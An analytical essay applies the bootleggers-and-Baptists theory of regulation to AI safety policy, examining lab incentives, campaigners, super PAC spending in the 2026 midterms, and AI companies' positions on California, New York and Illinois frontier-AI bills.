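Each laboratory does better by training fast, whatever the other one does. Both would do better if neither trained fast, since they would net 70 each instead of 40. AI safety researchers describe the race between developers this way, and economists describe cartels the same way. The two cases differ in how an agreement affects everyone else. Suppose slower progress means that customers lose 80 by missing out on better products and the public gains X from fewer accidents. The laboratories gain 60 between them, so the agreement is good for society as a whole only if X is more than 20.

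The laboratories would want this agreement even if X were zero, so their support for it isn't evidence that AI is dangerous. A laboratory that slows down alone drops from 40 to 20, so profit is unlikely to be its motive. The example assumes that the market stays the same size. If better models bring in many new customers, slowing down together saves the laboratories less and could cost them money, which would leave them no reason to form a cartel.

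Felstead would like the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission to say when they would weigh a safety agreement's benefits instead of condemning it outright. He doesn't want a general exemption from antitrust law for AI companies. He thinks a law requiring developers to stop at specified levels of capability would be the cleanest solution, though he considered one unlikely soon. Such a law would also let officials set and change the pace, which answers part of the worry about a cartel. Yandle would presumably ask whether the companies had advised those officials.

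### The accusers' own interests

Several of the people who accuse AI companies of self-interest also have money at stake. Andreessen invests in AI companies, and Le Pogam runs a start-up. Sacks, who accused Anthropic of harming start-ups, is a venture capitalist, and venture capitalists invest in start-ups. On the other side, Reid Hoffman, who called Anthropic "one of the good guys" after Sacks's attack, is a partner at Greylock, which he said had invested in the company.

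Yandle's theory deals more with the people who want a rule than with those who fight it. But his Sunday closing story would also have included bar owners, who lost a day's trade and so had a reason to tell legislators that the Baptists were hysterical and that bootleggers were behind the law. They would have been right about the bootleggers, but that would not have shown how much harm Sunday drinking did. If running AI companies makes Altman's and Amodei's arguments suspect, Andreessen's and Sacks's interests make theirs suspect too. Critics such as Karpf, who wants stricter rules and has no obvious stake in any of these companies, are harder to dismiss in this way.

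## The campaigners, their opponents and who pays them

People who call AI companies bootleggers usually think of the Baptists as the researchers who warn that AI could cause human extinction. But consumer groups, trade unions, opponents of data centres and the companies' own employees also want laws on AI. All these groups ask for different things, get their money from different places and don't always trust one another.

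### Who fills the Baptist's role

The Future of Life Institute, a US nonprofit, has organised two of the best-known campaigns about extinction. In March 2023 it published an open letter asking for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. In October 2025 it called for a ban on developing superintelligence (AI that far exceeds people at almost everything) until the public supports it and scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely. More than 50,000 people signed, according to the Center for AI Safety. CBS News reported that they included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, as well as the conservative media figures Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck, whose names the organisers hoped would appeal to President Trump's supporters.

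Consumer groups worry more about corporate power and daily life. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) quotes Rick Claypool of the consumer-rights organisation Public Citizen as saying that AI companies had underestimated how much people despise data centre construction. *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (Campaign Legal Center, 2026) cites a Gallup poll in which 70 percent of Americans opposed building AI data centres in their area, mostly because of the environment and quality of life. Every large AI developer needs data centres, so people who oppose them make poor partners for an AI company.

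Trade unions worry mainly about jobs, and civil-rights groups about biased decisions in areas like hiring and policing. Yandle counted workers as well as companies among those who want protection from new technology, so in his scheme a union that wants to limit automation to protect its members' wages is partly a bootlegger, even if its members sincerely think the limit is fair.

The companies' own staff know the most about the risks and also earn their living from the product. In 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic asked AI companies to stop using agreements that prevent staff from criticising them over risk. Six of the 13 signed anonymously, The Hill reported. The group's demand could only cause trouble for their employers, so they fit Yandle's idea of a Baptist fairly well.

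### Where campaigners and companies want the same rule

The table compares these campaigners' requests with those of the companies.

| Measure | Campaigners, scientists and staff | AI companies |
|---|---|---|
| Halt | A six-month pause (2023 letter); a ban on superintelligence until it is safe (2025 statement) | A way for everyone to slow down later, if necessary (Anthropic and OpenAI, 2026) |
| Licensing | A safety review before a product reaches 100 million people (Marcus, 2023) | Licences (OpenAI and Microsoft, 2023); no advance approval (both, 2025); power for officials to block dangerous models (Anthropic, 2026) |
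| Liability | Liability for harm that AI causes (2023 letter) | Liability for careless companies, even those that follow the rules (Anthropic, 2026) |
| Audits | Auditing and certification (2023 letter) | Independent audits (OpenAI, 2023); evaluators inside companies (Anthropic and OpenAI, 2026) |
| Disclosure | Freedom for staff to criticise their employers (2024 letter) | Companies report test findings and serious incidents (Anthropic, 2026) |

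The two sides are closest on audits and furthest apart on a halt. The leading developers are trying to build something close to superintelligence, so they would have reason to oppose a ban on it, just as Yandle's bootlegger would have opposed a ban on Sunday drinking. It is hard to name a company that would profit from such a ban, and Congress hasn't passed one. Yandle would predict this for a cause with Baptists and no bootleggers, but a ban on the main ambition of several very rich companies would be hard to pass even if his theory were wrong.

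Anthropic and the 13 employees both say they want disclosure, but Anthropic proposes that companies publish their own findings, while the employees wanted staff to be able to contradict what their company says.

Some cooperation has been open and has required little of either side. In April 2024 BSA, a trade group for software companies, wrote to Congress with the Center for AI Safety, the consumer group Public Knowledge and two other organisations. They asked Congress to fund all the AI work planned by NIST, the federal standards agency, and more than 80 organisations, companies and universities signed the letter, according to the Federation of American Scientists (2024), one of the organisers. This is the cooperative form of the coalition, in which the two sides knowingly help each other. Software companies benefit from official standards they can cite, and campaigners want someone outside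 the companies to measure the dangers.

### The employees' letter of July 2026

On July 28, 2026, staff at the leading AI companies published an open letter titled "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signatures that day, 267 of them anonymous, according to the copy of the list in *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026). The signers included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta.

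The signers said their companies might be close to automating AI research, which could make AI improve faster than people can understand or control it. Each company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone. The signers asked the US government to back international work on the technology and rules that a coordinated slowdown would require, but they did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, said the signers he had talked to didn't want a pause but wanted the option of one (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

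The request was vague enough for people who disagreed with one another to sign it. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* describes a Google employee who thought pacing might do more harm than good, but signed because a plan would be better than a panicked response to a crisis. John Schulman, chief scientist of the start-up Thinking Machines, preferred that the laboratories design the mechanisms voluntarily before the government stepped in.

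Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the letter. According to *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (thezvi), which used LinkedIn for employee numbers, about 9.8 percent of Anthropic's staff had signed by that evening, compared with 3.3 percent of OpenAI's and 1.9 percent of Google's AI staff. Anthropic attracts people who worry about AI, which may account for much of the difference. It had also argued hardest for a slowdown, so its staff risked the least by signing.

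Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that, according to Altman, OpenAI helped to shape the letter's wording. Two nonprofits, Encode AI and Guidelight AI Standards, helped to organise it. Anthropic had called for a global pause mechanism in early June, and Gizmodo's *OpenAI Joins Anthropic in Call for International AI Watchdog* reports that OpenAI asked for an international body with similar aims the following week. Employees of the two companies who signed the letter were therefore asking for something their employers already wanted. They may be sincere, but their signatures are weaker evidence of independence than those on the 2024 letter.

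The signatures from Meta are more informative, because employees who signed were publicly disagreeing with the person who runs the company. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* reports that on the day Meta's chief scientist signed, Mark Zuckerberg complained that rival laboratories' talk was "overwhelmingly filled with doom".

Critics immediately called the letter an attempt by incumbents to protect themselves. It is hard to see how it could do that yet, because it contains no threshold, test or licence, the kind of detail in which Yandle looked for bootleggers. A stronger objection is that companies can gain by agreeing to spend less on competing with one another, as in the earlier example of two laboratories, and that employees who own shares would gain too. Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, complained more simply that the companies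 "could just stop". But a laboratory that stopped alone would lose its market to the others, so a company that wanted everyone to slow down might still keep going.

Some campaigners thought the letter far too mild. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the oldest groups to warn about extinction, said it was "softpedaling". He objected that engineers who disagreed about whether their bridge would collapse wouldn't begin a joint statement with how much it might improve people's commutes. He didn't need to keep any company's endorsement, so he could be blunter than the people who did.

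### The two election funds

A super PAC is a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on US elections, as long as it doesn't coordinate with the candidates it supports. AI companies and their investors have funded two networks of super PACs with opposite goals.

Leading the Future started in August 2025 and wants light national regulation. Its money came almost entirely from Marc Andreessen, his business partner Ben Horowitz, their venture capital firm, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna. Sources disagree on the total. Truthdig's *Data Center Group Spent Millions to Influence Ohio Election* gives $125.79 million by October 29, 2026, made up mostly of $50 million from the firm, $25 million from each of its two founders and $12.5 million from each of the Brockmans. Libnanews' *Democratic primacy of 2028* gives $75.98 million, based on the committee's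 federal filing, which runs to October 14. The difference is almost exactly the $50 million listed for the firm, so the larger total may count that money twice, once under the firm and again under its founders. A large gift after October 14 could also explain the difference.

Two former members of Congress, the Republican Chris Stewart and the Democrat Brad Carson, lead Public First, a network that supports stricter AI rules. Its central organisation, Public First Action, is a nonprofit that can campaign on policy without naming its donors. The nonprofit is tied to three super PACs, one for Republicans, one for Democrats and one for both, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026).

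Anthropic announced a $20 million gift to Public First Action on February 12, 2026, and another $20 million on July 21. In July it said that Public First Action could not use either gift to influence an election, a restriction it hadn't mentioned in February. Amodei gave the network $1 million himself, Sledge reports.

Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* says that half of Public First Action's $80 million came from Anthropic. This seems to compare Anthropic's gifts after July with a total from June, when it had given only $20 million. If the June total was right, other donors had given about $60 million by the end of that month, and Anthropic's share was a quarter then and at most 40 percent after its second gift. Public First says it spent a little over $63 million on the midterm elections, so it could have paid for nearly all of this with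 other donors' money, if they allowed it. The restriction still doesn't keep Anthropic's money entirely out of politics, because a gift for public education leaves more of the other donors' money for campaigning.

Anthropic's funding of Public First is another example of the cooperative form, and a much closer match to the Arkansas liquor stores that paid for churches' campaigns. Anthropic supplies money, while Public First has former politicians from both parties and can appeal to voters who would never take advice from an AI company. Shogren's model predicts such subsidies when a company's own lobbying persuades nobody. However, Anthropic announced its gifts itself, which a bootlegger who needed to stay hidden wouldn't have done. Stewart and Carson also resemble the broker in the coordinated form because they bring donors and politicians together, but they no longer hold office and can't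 pass a law.

Whether Anthropic is a bootlegger here depends on what it expects to gain. In its February announcement, Anthropic (2026) listed four priorities that it shared with Public First Action:

- Transparency about how the leading developers manage risk.
- A strong federal framework, with no override of state laws unless Congress enacts stronger safeguards.
- Export controls on AI chips.
- Targeted rules against AI-enabled biological weapons and cyberattacks.

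Anthropic denied that these four policies were for its own benefit. It said they would bring more scrutiny of companies like itself, and that transparency rules should cover only the most powerful models. This is a fair answer for three of the policies. Keeping state laws, for instance, leaves Anthropic with more rules to follow. But the answer doesn't hold for export controls, which put the burden on chip sellers and Anthropic's Chinese rivals.

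### What the money did in November

Most of the figures below come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, published after the November 3, 2026 elections.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Spent on the midterms | At least $54 million | More than $63 million, by its own count |
| Spent on the Bores primary | $8 million against him | $15 million for him |
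| Congressional candidates who won | 41 of 48, with two races undecided | 10 of 17 |

Leading the Future's higher success rate is weak evidence of its influence, because it spent widely on safe seats. Sledge found that only 5 percent of the AI super PACs' direct spending went to contested general-election races. Leading the Future may still have gained some goodwill by backing candidates who were going to win anyway.

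The networks fought hardest over Alex Bores, a New York state legislator who wrote an AI safety bill and ran for Congress. He lost the Democratic primary in June, although Public First spent nearly twice as much for him as Leading the Future spent against him. Leading the Future seems to have lost donations as a result of its victory. OpenAI employees objected so strongly that Brockman dropped a planned second gift of $25 million. In October the venture capitalist Ron Conway, its only named Democratic donor, said through a spokesperson that he wouldn't give again.

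The fund's advertisements often had little to do with AI. Koltai (2026) analysed more than 300 online video campaigns in *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*. One told voters in Utah that a Democrat had "fought back against MAGA", while another in Texas praised a Republican as a "MAGA warrior". Leading the Future supported both men. McLaughlin and colleagues argue that lobbyists need moral cover. These advertisements suggest that the fund couldn't find any in AI policy that voters liked, so it borrowed each party's cause instead.

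Build American AI, a group linked to Leading the Future, made a public-interest case. It bought at least $2.54 million of television advertising in Ohio, where data centres were a big issue in the Senate race. The advertisements praised the work that data centres bring to electricians and engineers, and did not endorse a candidate. This is the covert form, in which the people who expect to profit make the moral argument themselves. Some electricians surely agree with that argument. If they campaigned for it independently, they would be the Baptists, or perhaps bootleggers, since they want the work.

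Leading the Future's spending did not reliably secure candidates' loyalty or their election. It spent over $2 million on advertisements supporting Byron Donalds, who won the race for governor of Florida but supported state AI rules that its funders oppose. It also gave heavily to Ben McAdams, the Utah Democrat, who says he wants federal guardrails. Leading the Future and a related committee, Building the Future, together spent $4.8 million on Darline Graham, a Republican senator from South Carolina, according to *Dems made Big Tech a foil* by Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler. She lost, although Trump had won the state by 18 points.

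Public First helped elect Scott Wiener of California and Manny Rutinel of Colorado, both of whom had written state AI laws. But some of Public First's candidates would probably have won without its help, because 2026 was a very good year for Democrats and two-thirds of voters said in the NBC exit poll that AI would do society more harm than good.

Forty-three cities also voted to restrict data centres. These votes are a problem for Yandle's claim that both groups are necessary, because AI companies had reason to oppose the restrictions and no business obviously paid to promote them. Some businesses probably profit, such as owners of existing data centres nearby, but that doesn't show they campaigned. The votes look more like Dwight Lee's case of angry voters getting a law without help from bootleggers. Yandle's claim was about rules that last, though, and it is too early to say whether these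 will.

### Are paid safety researchers bootleggers?

Andreessen argued in 2023 that some of the apparent Baptists were really bootleggers, because universities, think tanks and campaign groups paid them to spread alarm. He named AI safety experts, AI ethicists and AI risk researchers, who he said were "paid to be doomers".

Andreessen's evidence was thin. Alan Jacobs, who published an annotated copy of his essay, followed the link on the word "universities". It led to a Stanford project in which researchers who already worked there had examined both AI's benefits and its dangers. They found many benefits and some reasons for concern.

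The claim also stretches Yandle's definition. A bootlegger profits from the rule, while a safety researcher draws a salary whether or not a bill passes. A law might even reduce donations if donors decided the problem was under control. Yandle didn't call salaried ministers bootleggers, because closing the bars on Sunday didn't raise their pay.

A few people in AI safety fit the definition of a bootlegger, such as an evaluator who lobbies for a law requiring outside audits. Suspicion should fall on those people and the clauses they would profit from, not on everyone with a grant.

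Andreessen's reasoning also applies to many more people than he intended. He stands to make far more from light regulation than any safety researcher could make from strict regulation. Leading the Future pays strategists to warn about regulation, and free-market think tanks pay analysts to write about regulatory capture. If a salary made their arguments worthless, lawmakers could listen only to unpaid volunteers, few of whom have time to read a long bill.

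Donors who fear that AI could cause human extinction tend to fund people who share that fear. Those people may all be sincere, but lawmakers will hear from more of them than they would without the funding. The same is true of critics of regulation who are funded by investors. The number of experts on one side therefore partly reflects funding and shouldn't count for much on its own.

Funding matters more when it comes from a company with a stake in the law. A group that gets up to 40 percent of its money from Anthropic has a reason to avoid embarrassing Anthropic. One test of the group's independence is whether it ever asks for something Anthropic opposes. The four priorities from February can't show this, because they were Anthropic's own. The Campaign Legal Center, which wants tighter limits on political money, doesn't accept that Anthropic is on the public's side. It groups Anthropic with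 OpenAI, Andreessen and Horowitz as AI donors who had together given over $180 million to influence policy by September.

### The coalition against the rules

Yandle's theory explains who demands a law, and it also applies to opponents of state AI rules such as the super PAC Leading the Future, which wants a national law. In Fox News' *AI-backed super PAC expands into multiple GOP primaries after claiming early wins*, its strategist Zac Moffatt says that it supports candidates who see the need for a national regulatory framework. Those candidates oppose a patchwork of state rules. A national law that overrode state laws would save AI companies the expense of following many different ones, so these companies are the coalition's bootleggers.

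The Baptists among the opponents dislike AI safety rules for reasons other than profit. Some are scientists who want to inspect and modify models without a company's permission. Free-speech advocates might object that rules about a model's output regulate expression. Others, usually on the free-market side, distrust regulators in general.

The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, belongs to this last group and applies Yandle's theory to AI safety campaigners. It is more generous than Andreessen and says that many of the campaigners are "undoubtedly sincere", but argues that the outcome is the same because their warnings make it respectable for large companies to back rules that burden small ones. It would prefer private governance, in which insurers and standard-setting bodies compete to certify AI systems and lose business if they certify unsafe ones.

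The argument that large AI companies gain from safety rules depends on those rules costing small companies more, which isn't true of rules that exempt them. R Street offers credit-rating agencies as a model for private governance, but before the 2008 financial crisis those agencies gave top ratings to mortgage investments that soon collapsed, and the banks selling the investments had paid for the ratings. Competition between the agencies didn't prevent this and may have made it worse. An insurer also can't pay out on a catastrophe large enough to bankrupt it. Private governance has bootleggers too, since insurers and certifiers would earn the fees.

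The defenders of open-weight models have more obvious commercial allies. In July 2026, a few days before "Pacing the Frontier", Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and others supported a letter that presented openness as the way to make AI safe. Nvidia sells the chips that run these models, and Microsoft rents out computing power, so both can profit from a model they give away or didn't make. Willison noted that Anthropic didn't sign. Three days later Anthropic published its own position, which also matched its products fairly well. It said it had never advocated a ban on open-weight models but wanted a crackdown on copying models by training on their output.

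Academic researchers who campaign for open models would presumably continue if Nvidia lost interest, so calling them a front for Nvidia would be as unfair as calling Hinton a front for OpenAI. Where they campaign separately from the companies, the alliance is noncooperative, like that of the cigarette makers and anti-smoking groups that both wanted tighter rules on e-cigarettes.

Opponents of regulation also have an advantage that Yandle's bootleggers lacked. Jesse Hunt, Leading the Future's spokesman, pointed out after the election that AI regulation needs 60 votes in the Senate. This means 41 senators can block a bill. A group that only wants to block one doesn't need voters to like its reasons, so moral cover is less important to it than to a group trying to pass a law. But the national framework that Leading the Future wants also needs 60 votes, so the group can't get everything it wants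 by blocking bills.

Competition with China is the most common moral argument in this coalition. The economist Christian Catalini asked why China would wait if American laboratories slowed down, and people with no financial stake in AI companies can share that worry. Leading the Future's allies say that strict rules would hand China the lead. Anthropic also cites China, but in support of export controls, saying that selling China advanced chips would give it the lead. Voters seem to have cared less about China than either side did. Greta Joynes, a Republican technology lobbyist, said after the election that "beat China" hadn't resonated in the places where her party needed it to.

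## Which companies backed which bills, 2024 to 2026

Congress has not passed a law on the safety of the most capable AI models, so state legislatures have written the rules. California's legislature passed a strict bill in 2024, which the governor vetoed, and a lighter one in 2025, which he signed. New York passed a law later that year, and Illinois passed one in 2026. AI companies argued about most of these bills in letters, testimony and statements to reporters, so their positions can be compared with the theory's predictions.

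Under the theory, companies back rules that favour them. In the earlier worked example, the large companies lost from any rule that exempted the small one. The main state bills all exempted small developers from the heaviest duties, so large companies that cared only about profit should have opposed all of them, and the strictest ones most strongly. Small companies should have had little reason to care.

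### SB 1047 and its opponents

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. According to McKay's *OpenAI Joins Opposition to California's AI Safety Bill*, the bill covered AI systems that cost more than $100 million to develop. Developers would have had to test these systems for catastrophic risks before release and keep the ability to shut them down. They would also have had to take "reasonable care" to prevent a catastrophe and send the state's attorney general a statement of compliance, according to Digital Insurance's *OpenAI says California's controversial AI bill will hurt innovation*. Companies that didn't comply could have faced lawsuits and civil penalties.

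The bill was milder than the licensing Altman had proposed to the US Senate a year earlier, because it would not have required developers to get government approval before releasing a model. Most of the industry still opposed it.

In June 2024, Meta's deputy chief privacy officer, Rob Sherman, wrote that California's AI bill "fundamentally misunderstands" AI, according to *Big Tech and the little guy* (2024), a political newsletter. He argued that it would discourage developers from publishing their models by making them liable for scenarios they could not prevent. The Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI* quotes his complaint about "unrealistic obligations on open source providers". This public-interest argument suited Meta's business, because Meta let anyone download its Llama models and the bill therefore threatened it more than companies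 that kept their models on their own servers.

ThePrint reports that Google also wrote to Wiener with concerns. The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024) describes long letters to lawmakers from Meta, Google and Microsoft. Microsoft had called for licences in 2023. All three companies said little about the bill's whistleblower protections, and Google declined to comment on them. Complying with those protections would have cost almost nothing, but they would have made it safer for staff to contradict their employers.

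The California Chamber of Commerce (2024) and other trade groups asked Governor Gavin Newsom to veto SB 1047. They agreed that AI safety rules were "critical" but objected to the bill's liability risks, shutdown duties and "know your customer" rule, which would have required cloud companies to check who was buying large amounts of computing power. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (2024) told State Senator Scott Wiener, who introduced the bill, that it would put "unnecessary and arbitrary obstacles" in the way of a competitive industry. More than 140 start-ups, led by the start-up investor Y Combinator, signed an open letter against the bill, according to From the New World, a newsletter that also campaigned against it.

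Very few of those start-ups could have spent $100 million on a model, so most opposed a bill that would not have applied to them. The worked example doesn't predict this because it leaves out suppliers. Many AI start-ups build their products on someone else's model, often a free one, and would suffer if Meta stopped publishing its models. A start-up that rents a lot of computing power would also have had to identify itself under the "know your customer" rule. Investors had another reason to object, because they hope the companies they fund will one day be big enough for the law to cover.

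On August 21, 2024, OpenAI joined the opponents of Wiener's bill. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote to Wiener that federal agencies should handle chemical, biological and nuclear risks because those risks were matters of national security. He thought states would compete with Washington for a small number of experts, and that the bill might drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of California. He asked for national policies "rather than a patchwork of state laws" (OpenAI, 2024).

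Wiener replied that OpenAI "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill", according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). This was nearly right, since Kwon objected to state officials enforcing rules on weapons risks but didn't argue that any of the duties were unreasonable. That argument would have been awkward because Altman had asked the Senate for compulsory safety tests before release.

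Kwon also named three congressional bills that OpenAI supported. As he described them, they would have given the government's AI Safety Institute legal backing, widened access to AI research resources, and improved AI education. None of them would have required OpenAI to do anything. OpenAI may have sincerely believed that AI rules belong in Washington. But insisting on national rules has much the same short-term effect as opposing any rules when Congress isn't close to passing them.

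Kwon did see a role for states in narrower matters, such as biased hiring, deepfakes, and help with building data centres and power plants, which OpenAI needed.

### What Anthropic asked for

Anthropic bargained over SB 1047 in more detail than any other large developer. On July 23, 2024, it wrote to the chair of the Assembly committee considering the bill that it would not support the bill as it stood, but promised to do so if lawmakers made a long list of changes (Anthropic 2024).

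Anthropic's main objection was to what it called "pre-harm enforcement". Under the version of the bill it criticised, a developer's safety plan had to provide "reasonable assurance" against a catastrophe and consider guidance from a new state agency, the Frontier Model Division. The state could sue over a weak plan even if nobody had been harmed. Anthropic argued that nobody knew enough about AI safety for officials to set standards. Its own safety policy was less than a year old, and applying it to a product launch had uncovered many ambiguities.

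Anthropic proposed instead that companies write and publish their own plans. The state could punish a company for having no plan, failing to follow its plan or lying about it. If a catastrophe happened, the quality of the plan would help decide whether the company was liable, even if a customer had misused its model. Anthropic explained this by comparing AI models with laptops. A laptop maker can't realistically prevent a terrorist from using a laptop to plan an attack, but an AI developer can train a model to refuse to help.

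Some of Anthropic's other requests would have made things easier for the company. It wanted 15 days to report a safety incident, up from 72 hours, and narrower whistleblower protections that excluded contractors' staff. It also wanted to delete a section on uniform prices for computing power and AI models, which it called unrelated to catastrophic risk. Uniform prices would probably have helped small buyers, because large buyers of computing power can usually negotiate discounts. This request looks more like a bootlegger's than any other on the list, though Anthropic was right that the section had little to do with catastrophes.

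Other requests would have helped smaller companies. A business that modified someone else's model would have counted as the developer of a new one only after spending $10 million or 10 percent of the original model's cost, whichever was greater. An existing state agency could have raised the bill's threshold. Amodei said in 2026 that Anthropic had objected to SB 1047's threshold, but in the July letter Anthropic accepted $100 million as a starting point and called a safety policy like its own "a reasonable burden" for any company able to train such a model.

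Anthropic wanted to keep the parts of the bill that it already followed, such as having a safety plan, and drop several that would have been new to it. A self-interested company would do that, but so would people who had designed the plan themselves and thought it worked. The liability clause is harder to explain by self-interest, because Anthropic would have faced the same risk as every other large developer.

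In August the committee adopted many of these changes and rejected others. Anthropic (2024) told Newsom, on the same day as OpenAI's letter to Wiener, that the result was about halfway between the original bill and its own version. The amended bill dropped the Frontier Model Division but gave some of its powers to another agency, which could now set binding rules for private auditors. It required developers to undergo audits, and Anthropic worried that the auditors might neglect the core safety issues. It kept the identity checks, the short reporting deadlines and the broad whistleblower protections.

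Amodei, who signed the letter, thought the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but added that Anthropic wasn't certain. He expected the bill to affect Anthropic and other large developers and to exempt most smaller ones. He never asked Newsom to sign it. Newsom vetoed the bill the following month.

Anthropic was the only large developer described here that told the governor the bill was probably worth having, though a company that badly wanted the law would presumably have pushed harder.

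### SB 53

Wiener returned in 2025 with a narrower bill, SB 53. He appealed directly to the large AI companies, worked with Newsom's office and followed advice from experts the governor had asked for a report, according to *Gavin Newsom signs first-in-nation AI safety law* (2025). Newsom signed the bill on September 29, 2025.

California's SB 53 makes large developers disclose their safety protocols and report serious incidents. KQED's *SF's Anthropic Backs California AI Safety Bill After Newsom Vetoed 1st Attempt* (2025) gives the reporting deadline as 15 days. The California Governor's Office (2025) says the law also protects staff who disclose significant risks and lets the attorney general seek civil penalties. Companies with revenue below $500 million are exempt from its main duties. The law doesn't require audits or include SB 1047's liability for catastrophes.

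The California AI law that Newsom signed in 2025 provides for public cloud computing for smaller developers and researchers, according to Axios' *Newsom signs major California AI bill* (2025). This could lower costs for the leading companies' potential competitors, which would be strange in a law that bootleggers had designed to protect incumbents.

Anthropic endorsed SB 53 on September 8, 2025, saying that it still preferred national rules to "a patchwork of state regulations" but that AI would advance before Washington agreed on any (Anthropic 2025). OpenAI had also complained of a patchwork when it argued against SB 1047, but Anthropic didn't treat the problem as a reason to wait for national rules.

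Anthropic was the only large AI company that publicly supported the bill, according to Axios. It announced its support in the last days of the legislative session, after Wiener had done most of the bargaining, so its support probably did not decide the outcome.

OpenAI and Meta did not publicly oppose SB 53, though OpenAI disliked California's approach. Its policy chief, Lehane, said America leads best with "clear, nationwide rules". After Newsom signed the bill, an OpenAI spokesperson said it would be "a critical path toward harmonization with the federal government" if California implemented it correctly (SiliconANGLE, 2025).

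The companies had less reason to fight SB 53 than SB 1047, because most of them already published safety plans and the new bill did not threaten them with large damages after a disaster. A profit motive explains well why OpenAI and Meta fought SB 1047 but not SB 53. It explains less well why Anthropic endorsed SB 53, since a company that disliked the expense could have kept quiet.

### New York's RAISE Act

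Alex Bores, the state legislator whose run for Congress the two AI election funds later fought over, authored New York's RAISE Act. Like SB 53, the act requires developers to explain how they manage catastrophic risks. Large developers must also make disclosures much like a registration, name the people responsible, and pay towards the cost of running the scheme, according to Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026). The act has no whistleblower protections, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

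The legislature first passed a version that required independent audits. *Show Your Work* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026) says the audit requirement then "was quietly stripped" during months of negotiations in which the industry had a lot of influence.

The industry seems to have worked quietly on the details, as Yandle's bootleggers would, but the change made the law cheaper for every company it covers without making it harder on newcomers. The centre doesn't say which companies pressed for the change, so its account is little evidence of whether OpenAI and Anthropic wanted audits at the time. Both companies soon had an opportunity to state their positions in Illinois.

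### Two bills in Illinois

In spring 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic publicly took opposite sides on Illinois bill SB 3444. Fortune (2026) reports that the bill would have protected developers of the most capable models from liability for killing or seriously injuring 100 or more people, or for causing more than $1 billion in property damage. The protection would have applied even if the AI had helped someone make a chemical, biological or nuclear weapon. According to the text published by the Illinois General Assembly, a developer with a suitable safety protocol could meet one of the bill's conditions by accepting the European Union's safety requirements or making an agreement with a US federal agency.

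OpenAI backed SB 3444. Anthropic opposed it and called it a "get-out-of-jail-free card". After criticism, OpenAI's Lehane said that the company's blanket support for the bill had been an oversight and that it had never supported the liability shield, according to WIRED's *Illinois Lawmakers Just Passed America’s Strongest AI Safety Bill*. This explanation is not very convincing, since the shield was the bill's most important provision for a large developer.

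A company's desire for protection from lawsuits can be explained without a theory about moral cover. Anthropic's opposition is more interesting, because the shield would have protected Anthropic too. In 2024 it had asked for developers to share liability for catastrophes, so its position on this issue had not changed in two years.

Lawmakers announced a second bill, SB 315, on May 13, 2026, and the Senate passed it about a week later by 52 votes to 5, according to Schweikert's *Bill Regulating Powerful AI Models Advances* (2026). The House passed it unanimously, and Governor JB Pritzker signed it into law on July 6. It takes effect on January 1, 2027, but the audits don't begin until 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

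The version of Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* that the Senate passed has two tiers. A "frontier developer" is anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Frontier developers must publish basic information about each new model, such as its intended uses, and report serious incidents within 72 hours, or within 24 hours if lives are in danger.

A "large frontier developer" is one whose revenue, together with that of its affiliates, was above $500 million in the previous year. It has further duties:

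- Write, publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks.
- Hire an independent auditor every year, and publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report.
- Send the state regular summaries of the risks from models it uses internally.
- File a disclosure statement each year and pay a share of the cost of running the law.

A large developer can't operate a frontier model in Illinois without the disclosure statement. This requirement is close to the registration that Altman's 2023 written testimony offered as an alternative to licensing, because the text doesn't let officials decide whether the company may proceed.

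A large developer that breaks the rules faces a penalty of up to $1 million the first time and up to $3 million after that. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, $1 million is 0.2 percent of the total, while the EU's data protection law allows fines of up to 4 percent. The auditor must have no financial interest in the company and checks whether it has met the law's requirements, including following its own plan. The auditor doesn't judge whether the plan is good, which is why the NYU centre calls the audit "relatively modest".

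OpenAI and Anthropic both testified for SB 315. OpenAI spoke of a national standard that would apply only to the most capable models and the worst potential harms. Anthropic says it was the first AI developer to support the bill and that the law will "establish a baseline" for every leading developer.

Anthropic also asked for amendments, as did the state's emergency agency, Senate Republicans and the nonprofit Secure AI. Schweikert lists the resulting changes but doesn't say who asked for each one. The amendments clarified who may conduct audits, protected the companies' confidential information and delayed some duties from 2027 to 2028. They also added the disclosure statements and fees, and clarified that the law creates no civil liability. If Anthropic asked for that last change, the request would be hard to reconcile with its support for liability elsewhere.

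Anthropic's requests from July 2024 show how far the later laws came towards its position, and what else it had accepted by 2026.

| Anthropic's request in July 2024 | SB 1047 after the August changes | SB 53 | SB 315, as the Illinois Senate passed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies write and publish their own safety plans | Yes | Yes | Yes, but auditors check that they follow them |
| No new state agency | Partly | Yes | Yes |
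| 15 days to report an incident | No | Yes | No, 72 hours |
| No identity checks on cloud customers | No | Yes | Yes |
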